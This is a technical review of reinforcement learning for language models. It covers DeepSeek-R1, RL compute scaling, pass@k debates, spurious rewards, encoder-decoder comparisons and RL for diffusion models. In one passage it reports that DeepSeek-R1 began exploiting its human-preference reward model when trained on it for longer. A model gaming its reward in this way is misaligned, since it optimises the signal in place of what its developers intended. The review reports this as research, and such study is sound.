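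Answers also grew much longer over the run, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the model's own adaptation. But they also raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and report that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. The earlier limit had therefore been constraining the model, and at least the last part of the growth depended on raising it.

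R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at general writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating supervised training with further reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning used rewards for human preferences in only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit the reward model when trained on those rewards for longer. The checkable rewards, by contrast, had stayed useful for more than 10,000 steps.

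### How performance grows with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied whether the outcome of a long run is predictable from its early part. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For a fixed model and training set, they found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve in the training compute C:

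R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 0.30 for R₀, 0.60 for A, 2,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the pass rate would be 0.45 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.525 after 6,000 and 0.57 after 18,000, so each tripling of compute raises the pass rate by less than the one before.

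Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the actual results followed it closely. Three repeated runs of their recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

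Some technical choices changed the ceiling when the team added them to a basic recipe. Small numerical differences between sampling and training software, for example, distort the importance ratios. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced these differences and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing single choices from the finished recipe mainly affected speed and hardly changed the ceiling. Good recipes seem to contain several safeguards against instability that partly overlap.

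Two other changes had a clearer effect. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The predictions apply to new problems of the kind the model trained on. Accuracy on AIME improved alongside performance on these problems, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well such gains generalize.

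Later scaling work deals more with how to allocate compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and compares ways of allocating it, counting the compute used to evaluate rewards as well as to train. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. It studies reinforcement learning in general, not language modelling, so these laws may not apply to language models.

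### New ability or better odds

A rise in accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

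Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.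 In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program picking numbers at random would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME. The pattern also held for code, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

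They concluded that RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently, and that the base model limits what it can solve. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave nearly the same results. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method known as distillation, outperformed its base model at every k. Their evidence that the RLVR-trained model's answers were already probable under the base model is thin, because they compared answers to only two AIME problems.

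One reply is that the training runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. ProRL reported new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and its average pass@1 on them was already 0.235. Short training therefore mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, but the same study found that longer training could add modest improvements in reasoning.

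*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges the use of average pass@256. Repeated training on problems that the model already solves makes its answers less varied, which lowers the average even if the model is also learning to solve new problems. The study therefore followed only the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some of them became solvable during training. This is limited evidence that training helped, because a problem with a success rate of one in a thousand fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some of these problems could have been solved on a second test without any training. In another experiment, which avoids this objection, training only on the hardest problems raised average pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

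The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured probably depends on which problems dominate training, but it is still a real drawback. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and notes that the damage can only occur on problems the base model solves at least some of the time. The problems most at risk are those it solves unreliably.

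Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length, because every step has to be right. If a solution takes 60 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 650,000 attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds about 16% of the time. Training on shorter problems could produce that improvement without teaching any new kind of step. The base model already gave the solution a positive probability, as Yue and colleagues' account requires, but a few hundred sampled answers would almost never include it, so for anyone using the model, solving the problem is a new ability.

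Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning is undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and takes them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of outputs but not how the model represents arithmetic errors. Both can be right, since a model could gain some features without changing how it represents errors.

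### Wrong and random rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, it might sometimes work even when the reward is uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
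|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer with a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although it was unrelated to the answers and should have had no effect on average. The spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

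In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. If those rates had stayed the same, even a rise to 100% would have added less than 12 points, so the increase in code explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

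Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments on Qwen and Llama and attributes the unreliable results to contamination. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and describes the training as switching the model from reasoning to recall.

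Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that spurious rewards can also help in uncontaminated settings. They agree that clipping makes outputs more deterministic but show that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds gains for a Llama model that almost never wrote code, though only on two tasks. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

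Some reported gains may also reflect poor measurement of the models before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models. They argue that training should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without it. *Spurious Rewards* itself reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that an irrelevant one can sometimes give it a high score before training.

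### The contribution of the pretrained model

These results fit the theoretical argument that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. R1-Zero started with an accuracy of 15.6% on AIME. At that success rate, a group of sixteen answers contains at least one correct answer about 93% of the time.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* attributes DeepSeek-V3 Base's initial ability partly to its pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written reasoning. The DeepSeek team also found answers by OpenAI's models in some of the web pages, though it had not added such text deliberately. The team explains that this pretraining let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and improve the good ones. According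 to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added details about its training data in response to peer review, and toned down its human-like descriptions of the model.

The size of the base model mattered too. The DeepSeek preprint reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned better after learning from R1's solutions than after its own reinforcement learning. That agrees with the higher ceiling that Khatri and colleagues found for their larger model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that scaling laws usually treat either pretraining or reinforcement learning as given, so they do not show how more pretraining changes the returns on reinforcement learning. It studies this with chess models that learn first from human play and then from verifiable rewards.

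These results show that reinforcement learning can improve causal decoders. It worked with human preferences and with automatic checks, on models from 1.3 to 671 billion parameters, and some of the gains extended to people, tasks and problems outside the training data. Every model in these experiments was a decoder, so the results cannot show that decoders suit reinforcement learning better than other architectures do. An encoder-decoder with equally good pretraining might have improved as much or more.

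The contrast between Qwen and Llama also weakens any explanation based on the layout alone. Both are causal decoders, and Shao and colleagues trained them with the same rewards and algorithm, yet random rewards greatly improved Qwen but not Llama. The difference came from what the models had learned in pretraining.

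## Comparisons with encoder-decoder models trained on the same feedback

Researchers trained encoder-decoder models by reinforcement learning years before InstructGPT, mainly for machine translation. A translation model normally learns to predict each word of a human translation from the human's earlier words, but when translating it has only its own earlier words, including any mistakes. Its training objective also differs from the measures researchers use to judge translations. One such measure, BLEU, counts word sequences shared with a reference translation and has no gradient. A policy gradient avoids both problems because it uses the model's own samples and needs only the value of the score. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) credits Ranzato and colleagues (2016) and Wu and colleagues (2018) with showing this for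 translation, and adds that such projects typically kept some supervised training for stability. Minimum risk training, a related method from the same period, lowered the expected error over a set of sampled translations.

In 2020, Choshen and colleagues argued that some of the improvement in translation from reinforcement learning might come from making the model's already probable words more probable, whatever the reward. Their argument anticipated the later results with random rewards on Qwen. In 2022, the year of InstructGPT, the software library RL4LMs applied PPO-style training to T5 models, so the method was available for encoder-decoders when RLHF became widely known.

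### Translation, code and numbers

Attia and Fikri used GRPO to train two encoder-decoder translators with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each model translated an English sentence into another language, usually one with little training data such as Wolof, and then back into English. The reward was the similarity between the final English and the original, so training needed no human translations. They scored the models' translations from English against human ones on a 100-point measure of overlapping character sequences. Scores rose by 0.5 to 5.1 points across all six languages and both model sizes. Supervised training on the same round trips did worse in every case. But back-translation, an older supervised method that starts from text in the target language, did about as well on average as reinforcement learning.

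The reward was not based on the intermediate translation, so the translation could have turned into nonsense that only the model could decode. Attia and Fikri checked for this with separate language models. In five of the six languages, these models gave the translations a higher probability after training than before.

Palit and Sharma (2024), in *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning*, compared two encoder-decoders with two decoder-only models, training all four with PPO and the same automatic checks. The task was to move part of a Java method into a new method. The reward depended on whether the code parsed and compiled, and whether a program detected the intended change. The table shows how many of 122 unit tests each model's code passed.

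| Model | Layout | Supervised training only | Supervised training, then PPO | PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Encoder-decoder | 41 | 66 | 21 |
| PLBART | Encoder-decoder | 38 | 58 | 16 |
| CodeGPT-adapt | Decoder-only | 39 | 61 | 14 |
| CodeGen | Decoder-only | 40 | 63 | 9 |

Adding PPO to supervised training gained an average of 22.5 tests for the encoder-decoders and the same for the decoders. The exact match is a coincidence, since chance alone could shift each count by five or six. The four models differ in pretraining, and each was trained with only one random seed. Still, a large advantage for decoder-only models would probably have been visible. All four did badly when PPO started directly from the pretrained model, which fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

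Palit and Sharma's reward came entirely from programs, so their training was already a form of RLVR on encoder-decoders. The outputs were short, averaging about 240 tokens in the training data, and contained no written reasoning.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a policy gradient to even shorter outputs in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*. Their encoder-decoder reads a computer program and writes one number, such as the program's memory use, digit by digit. Training only the decoder with reinforcement learning raised the correlation between the predicted and true rankings from 0.935 to 0.967 on one dataset and from 0.536 to 0.598 on another. The predicted values remained hardly better than always guessing the average.

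In a separate experiment on tabular data, Chen and colleagues used a small network without attention to encode the input and an autoregressive decoder to generate the number. Reinforcement learning improved single predictions, but the model without it did better when only the best of many samples counted. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in decoder-only language models, so the narrower range of outputs seems to come more from the training method than from the architecture.

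### Encoder-decoder Gemma

Google's *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison that includes RLHF. The team converted Gemma 2, a family of open decoder-only models, into encoder-decoders. In their 2B-2B model, the encoder and decoder both started from the weights of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They removed the encoder's causal mask so that it could read the prompt in both directions. The decoder kept its mask and gained cross-attention layers, which they initialized with its self-attention weights. They built 9B-9B in the same way. For 9B-2B, which pairs a large encoder with a small decoder, the self-attention weights did not fit the cross-attention layers, so they initialized those layers randomly and trained only them for the first 1,000 steps.

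The converted models were then pretrained on up to 2 trillion more tokens. In the main version, the encoder received the first half of each text and the decoder predicted the second half. The 2B-2B and 9B-9B models performed about as well as the original Gemma 2 models after only tens of billions of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues next applied supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, using Gemma 2's data and recipe except for the learning rate, which they tuned for the encoder-decoders. The scores below are averages over eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and translation. The parameter counts leave out the word embeddings.

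| Model | Parameters | Score after supervised tuning | Score after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 billion | Not reported | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B | 4.0 billion | 46.4 | 46.1 |
| 9B-2B | 10.4 billion | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3 billion | Not reported | 59.6 |
| 9B-9B | 16.7 billion | 62.9 | 64.5 |

After RLHF, the encoder-decoders led the Gemma 2 models by 7.1 points at the smaller size and 4.9 at the larger, which is evidence against the idea that RLHF only works well on a single causal stack. However, RLHF changed the encoder-decoders' scores very little. The 2B-2B model lost 0.3 points and the 9B-9B model gained 1.6. Both already scored higher before RLHF than the finished Gemma 2 models, so the leads don't show that encoder-decoders learn more from RLHF.

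The study has no results for the two Gemma 2 models after supervised tuning but before RLHF, so how much RLHF changed their scores is unknown. Gemma 2 2B would have gained 2 points, more than 2B-2B did, if it had scored 37 before RLHF, but would have lost 2 points if it had scored 41.

Smaller models in the same study show that a gap of this size can appear without reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues pretrained decoder-only models with 15 to 780 million parameters, converted them into encoder-decoders, and gave both versions only supervised tuning. At 780 million parameters, the encoder-decoder scored 30.7 and the decoder-only model 23.5, a difference of 7.2 points.

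The tests are also a poor measure of whether RLHF achieved its purpose, because they mostly check whether answers are correct rather than whether people prefer them. How much people like the answers could change a lot even if the average score changed little, but the study did not measure people's preferences.

Zhang, Suganthan and Hora (2025) wrote in *T5Gemma*, Google's release announcement, that the gap between the encoder-decoder models and Gemma 2 "widens significantly across the board" after instruction tuning. It did widen on MMLU, where 2B-2B went from 5 points behind Gemma 2 2B to almost 12 ahead, but it narrowed in mathematics. On GSM8K, the 2B-2B model's lead fell from 18.0 points after pretraining to 12.7 after RLHF, and the 9B-9B model's lead fell from 9.6 to 4.3. On MATH-500, their leads fell from 7.0 to 3.8 and from 4.4 to 1.4, respectively. The decoder-only models therefore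 gained more from supervised tuning and RLHF combined on both mathematics tests. This is only suggestive, because the number of worked examples in the prompts changed between the two measurements and the results don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised tuning. But the overall average conceals the narrowing in mathematics, where RLVR has been used most.

### Sources of the encoder-decoder lead

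Like T5, the 2B-2B model takes about as much computation to run as a decoder-only model with half its parameters, in this case Gemma 2 2B. Measured response times on GSM8K were also similar. The comparison is therefore fair for someone limited by computation, but not for someone limited by memory. Gemma 2 9B has fewer parameters than 9B-2B and scored 9 points higher, though it is slower.

The encoder-decoders also had extra pretraining, which could explain their lead. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its average on the pretraining tests rose from 47.9 to 48.6, still below the 49.7 of 2B-2B, so extra training is unlikely to explain the whole pretraining lead. But they did not report this model's score after instruction tuning, where the lead was several times larger.

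Much of the encoder-decoder model's lead over Gemma 2 2B seems to come from reading the prompt in both directions. When Zhang and colleagues kept the causal mask in the encoder, the score after instruction tuning fell from 46.4 to 41.7. That was still 2.7 points above Gemma 2 2B, so the extra parameters, the extra training or the separate stacks probably contributed too. The pretraining objective mattered about as much as the mask. A 2B-2B model with the same layout that learned to restore missing spans of text scored 42.4. This comparison of objectives is imperfect, because only the main version also learned from a larger model's predictions.

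Two comparisons without RLHF support the importance of reading the prompt in both directions. In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared architectures at equal computation and found that the encoder-decoder performed best after pretraining and instruction tuning, which is supervised training on many tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the same two stages in a later scaling study, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* They also tested decoder-only models that could read the prompt in both directions during instruction tuning, which made them prefix language models. These models improved greatly, beating the encoder-decoders when the prompt contained no worked examples and coming close when it did. The encoder-decoders kept their lead only in quality for a given amount of computation.

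Changing the attention mask of a single stack can therefore provide much of the benefit of an encoder. Any advantage causal decoders have in reinforcement learning would have to outweigh the benefit of bidirectional attention that these studies found after supervised tuning.

In the scaling study, Zhang and colleagues also found that before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders did badly on tasks without worked examples in the prompt, and lagged well behind decoders even with examples. They suspect that the decoders' pretraining resembled the tests more closely. This weakness matters for RLVR because DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model with no instruction training, and an encoder-decoder would probably start such a run with fewer successes to learn from. Supervised tuning removed most of this handicap in the study, so a fair comparison should include it.

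In *T5Gemma 2*, the successor to the converted Gemma models, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) converted Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters into encoder-decoders and tuned them lightly on another model's outputs, without reinforcement learning. They compared these with decoder-only Gemma 3 models that had learned from a stronger teacher and gone through reinforcement learning. At the largest size, the encoder-decoder had the higher average in all five groups of tests, including 63.1 against 60.9 in science, mathematics and code. On HiddenMath, a mathematics test, Gemma 3 did better, scoring 35.1 against 28.8. But T5Gemma 2 scored higher on that test at 1 billion parameters, so the gap at the largest size is weak evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would improve T5Gemma 2 considerably, but they did not try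 it.

### The missing experiment on long reasoning

None of these encoder-decoders learned to write long reasoning through RLVR. The ones trained with automatic rewards wrote translations, short pieces of code or single numbers, and the reinforcement learning on the Gemma models was RLHF. A limited search of research papers and the web found no encoder-decoder or prefix language model trained by RLVR to write long reasoning, but an example may exist, especially among prefix models, which the search covered less well. There are few candidates among encoder-decoders, which *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes as "largely confined to the T5 family".

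The existing results may not extend to long reasoning, because the encoder processes only the prompt. Suppose a contest problem takes 100 tokens and the model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning. In a 2B-2B model, 99% of the tokens pass only through the decoder, which is about the size of Gemma 2 2B. The encoder's 2 billion parameters and bidirectional attention affect the reasoning only through the vectors for the 100 prompt tokens. The tests in the Gemma study favoured the encoder more than this example does. The GSM8K prompt, for instance, included eleven worked examples, while solutions to school problems are usually short. The encoder-decoder's lead might therefore shrink as answers grow longer, even if reinforcement learning works equally well on both architectures.

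However, encoder-decoders may handle long sequences better. In the scaling study, both types of model were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens in total. Beyond about 4,096 tokens, the decoders' predictions deteriorated sharply, while the encoder-decoders' worsened more gradually. The test measured how well the models predicted ordinary documents, which is different from keeping a long argument consistent.

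The experiment that would fill the gap is feasible with open models. The instruction-tuned T5Gemma models have already had supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the model page on Hugging Face. The pretrained versions, also released by Google, are therefore a cleaner starting point. T5Gemma 2 may suit long reasoning better, because its pretraining used outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the main version of the first generation.

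A good design would compare four models:

- a Gemma 3 model converted into an encoder-decoder
- the same Gemma 3 model with an equal amount of extra pretraining but no conversion
- the same model again, trained as a prefix language model
- a larger decoder-only model with as many parameters as the encoder-decoder

The second model would control for extra training and the fourth for size. The third would show whether any difference comes from bidirectional attention or from having separate encoder and decoder stacks. All four would first train on the same written solutions, so that each can solve some of the training problems before reinforcement learning begins. They would then use the same algorithm, problems, rewards, length limit and number of samples per problem, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

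The Gemma study could not isolate the improvement during reinforcement learning, which is the result of interest. Fitting the curve from Khatri and colleagues to each run would separate the starting accuracy from the speed of learning and the eventual ceiling. Plotting accuracy against both the number of sampled answers and GPU-hours would show whether a model with a given layout learns more from each answer or only produces answers in less GPU time. The results with Qwen are a reason to use test problems newer than the models and to repeat the runs with random rewards.

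Four runs as long as ProRL, the earlier project on a small model, would take about 64,000 GPU-hours in total. This is less than the longest single run by Khatri and colleagues, although repeated runs, larger models and the additional pretraining would increase the total. A second round could give the models a search tool and several turns of conversation, where the single causal stack should in theory have its clearest advantage.

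## Experiments on diffusion models and models that reason in hidden vectors

Encoder-decoders and prefix language models sample one token at a time, as decoder-only models do, so comparing the three can't show how much reinforcement learning depends on sampling this way. Masked diffusion models and models that reason in hidden vectors are a harder test, because a diffusion model can't efficiently compute the probability of a text it has finished, and a model that reasons in vectors may make no random choices until it starts its answer.

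### One text, many filling orders

Suppose a masked diffusion model answers Roger's problem with two tokens, "11" and "balls". It starts with two masks and can fill either position first. While both are masked, the network gives "11" a probability of 0.5 and "balls" a probability of 0.4. If the model fills in "11" first, the probability of "balls" rises to 0.6, so this order produces the text with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it fills in "balls" first, the probability of "11" stays at 0.5, so this order produces the text with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A perfectly consistent network would give the same product for both orders, but trained networks do so only approximately. If the two orders are equally likely, the true probability of the text is the average, 0.25.

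With two tokens, a program can sum over both orders. Ten tokens filled in one at a time have 3,628,800 possible orders, and an answer of a few hundred tokens has far too many to sum over. An autoregressive model doesn't need this sum because it generates tokens in only one order.

Pretraining avoids the problem by using the average of the logarithms. In the example, the two logarithms are −1.204 and −1.609, which average −1.407, while the logarithm of the true probability is −1.386. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so this number is a lower bound, usually called the evidence lower bound. A program can estimate it by masking random parts of the finished text and measuring how well the network restores them. Each mask takes one run of the network, and a few masks give a noisy estimate.

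The bound also describes a slightly different sampler from the one in use, because it assumes a random filling order. Raajesh and colleagues point out that models often write much better if they instead keep their most confident predictions at each step.

### Bounds and wrong answers

The remedy that takes the least compute comes from d1, a 2025 method that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models*. d1 masks the whole answer, runs the network once and multiplies the resulting token probabilities as if the tokens were independent. For "11 balls" this gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, when the true value is 0.25. An autoregressive model also needs only one pass, but in d1 the score for the last line of a long solution does not depend on the lines before it. wd1 keeps this estimate but replaces the importance ratio with a weight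 on each answer. Other methods use several passes to estimate the evidence lower bound.

A lower bound works well for making a good answer more likely, because raising the bound far enough forces the true probability up. It is less reliable for making a bad answer less likely, which GRPO relies on all the time. Suppose "11 balls" is wrong, and after an update the two orders give it probabilities of 0.48 and 0.04. The lower bound, which is the average of the logarithms, has fallen from −1.407 to −1.976. That looks like a large improvement, but the probability of the text has risen from 0.25 to 0.26.

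*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by raising the lower bound for good answers and lowering an upper bound for bad ones. If the upper bound falls far enough, the true probability must fall too. The upper bound is hard to estimate from a few masks, so the standard version of SPG uses an equal mixture of both bounds for bad answers. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model after training with different treatments of bad answers, averaged over three answer lengths. Countdown is a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic.

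| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Push down the lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Push down the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Push down the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Pushing down the lower bound on the probability of bad answers worked much better than ignoring those answers, so the bound and the true probability must usually move together. The mixture scored only 1 to 3 points higher than the lower bound on three of the tasks. The difference was largest on Sudoku, where training with the lower bound improved quickly and then stalled.

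On Countdown, the choice of masks affected accuracy more than the choice of bound. LLaDA generated its answers from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens, so the text never had gaps scattered throughout it during sampling. Estimating the upper bound with such scattered masks gave an accuracy of 45.4%. Masking tokens only within one block, with earlier blocks complete and later ones empty, raised accuracy to 69.3%. The same change made no difference on MATH-500. Scoring an autoregressive answer doesn't involve this choice, because it uses exactly the same contexts as sampling.

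### Scoring the path

The other family of methods treats the whole sequence of steps as the trajectory, so it doesn't have to estimate the probability of the finished text. The program records which positions the model filled at each step. The reward depends only on the finished text, so the average reward over paths equals the average reward over texts, and the policy gradient stays exact. If the model filled in "11" first, the program needs only the probability of that path, 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, and can ignore the other order.

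The program can score an autoregressive answer in one pass, but scoring a diffusion model's answer takes a pass for each step. Every position in the diffusion model can attend to every other, so each newly filled token changes all the vectors and the program must run the network again. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number of steps between 100 and 1,000.

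*d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation with an approximation called StepMerge. It divides the path into N segments and runs the network once per segment, treating the tokens within a segment as if the model had filled them all at once. With 128 steps and N = 16, each pass covers eight steps. With N = 1, the method is the same as d1's estimate, so the two families overlap. On Sudoku, training with a small N did not reliably give good results, while 16 segments did about as well as 32 or 64 with much less computation.

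Kunde and colleagues instead score only the steps at which the network is most uncertain. They also assign credit within an answer, using the fact that a diffusion model has a prediction for every masked position at any point. The program can therefore fill in all of them at once and check the result. If this quick completion is wrong but the finished answer is right, the step taken from that point gets an advantage of +1. If the quick completion is right, the step gets zero. PPO needs a second network for such estimates, and an autoregressive model can't produce them without writing out the rest of the answer.

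StepMerge leaves out one part of the path, the choice of which positions to fill. The usual rule of keeping the most confident predictions involves no random choice, so it has no probability to differentiate. Raajesh and colleagues instead draw the positions at random, favouring the confident ones, and add the log-probability of these draws to the update. Training can then make a good filling order more common. If the model came to fill in "11" first 80% of the time, the probability of "11 balls" would rise from 0.25 to 0.28 with no change in any token probability. The extra term needs no further passes because it depends only on outputs the network has already produced.

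A single pass can also give exact scores, but only for diffusion models with restricted attention. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, a filled position attends only to itself and to positions filled earlier, and masked positions don't attend to one another. This amounts to a causal mask that follows the order of filling rather than word order. The vectors at filled positions then stay fixed, and one pass over a sequence of twice the usual length gives every probability on the path.

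LLaDA was not trained to work under this restriction. When Wang and colleagues imposed it for scoring, the average log-probability per token was −3.05 instead of the true −0.13, or a typical token probability of 5% instead of 88%. Models trained for the restriction do much better. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, converted to this kind of diffusion, solved 62% of GSM8K before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation, it solved 67% with exact scoring and 63% with d1's estimate. Exact scoring with little computation therefore requires only that each choice depend on earlier choices alone, even if the model doesn't write from left to right. An ordinary causal decoder has this property from the start.

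### Results with 8 billion parameters

In July 2026, Raajesh and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy at an answer length of 512 tokens. UniGRPO and GDPO are two more methods based on the evidence lower bound.

| Method | What the program scores | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 79.8 | 34.6 |
| d1 | The answer, in one pass with every token masked | 81.3 | 39.4 |
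| wd1 | The same, with weights in place of ratios | 83.0 | 39.0 |
| UniGRPO | A lower bound | 82.7 | 39.4 |
| GDPO | A more accurate estimate of a lower bound | 85.0 | 41.4 |
| SPG | Lower and upper bounds | 84.5 | 41.8 |
| StepMerge | The tokens along the path | 84.8 | 41.2 |
| Mask-aware gradients | The tokens and positions along the path | 87.1 | 44.2 |

Small differences between the earlier methods mean little, because most of those scores come from the methods' own papers. The last two rows are more informative, because Raajesh and colleagues ran StepMerge themselves and changed only whether the program scored the positions. Scoring them added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MATH-500. In a separate timing test, three runs with different random seeds ended within 0.2 points of one another. Scoring the positions helped more when larger blocks gave the model more freedom over the order.

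With its better scoring, the mask-aware method completed fewer training steps an hour than SPG on eight GPUs (290 compared with 360), but it reached SPG's final accuracy on GSM8K sooner, after about 15 hours instead of 18.

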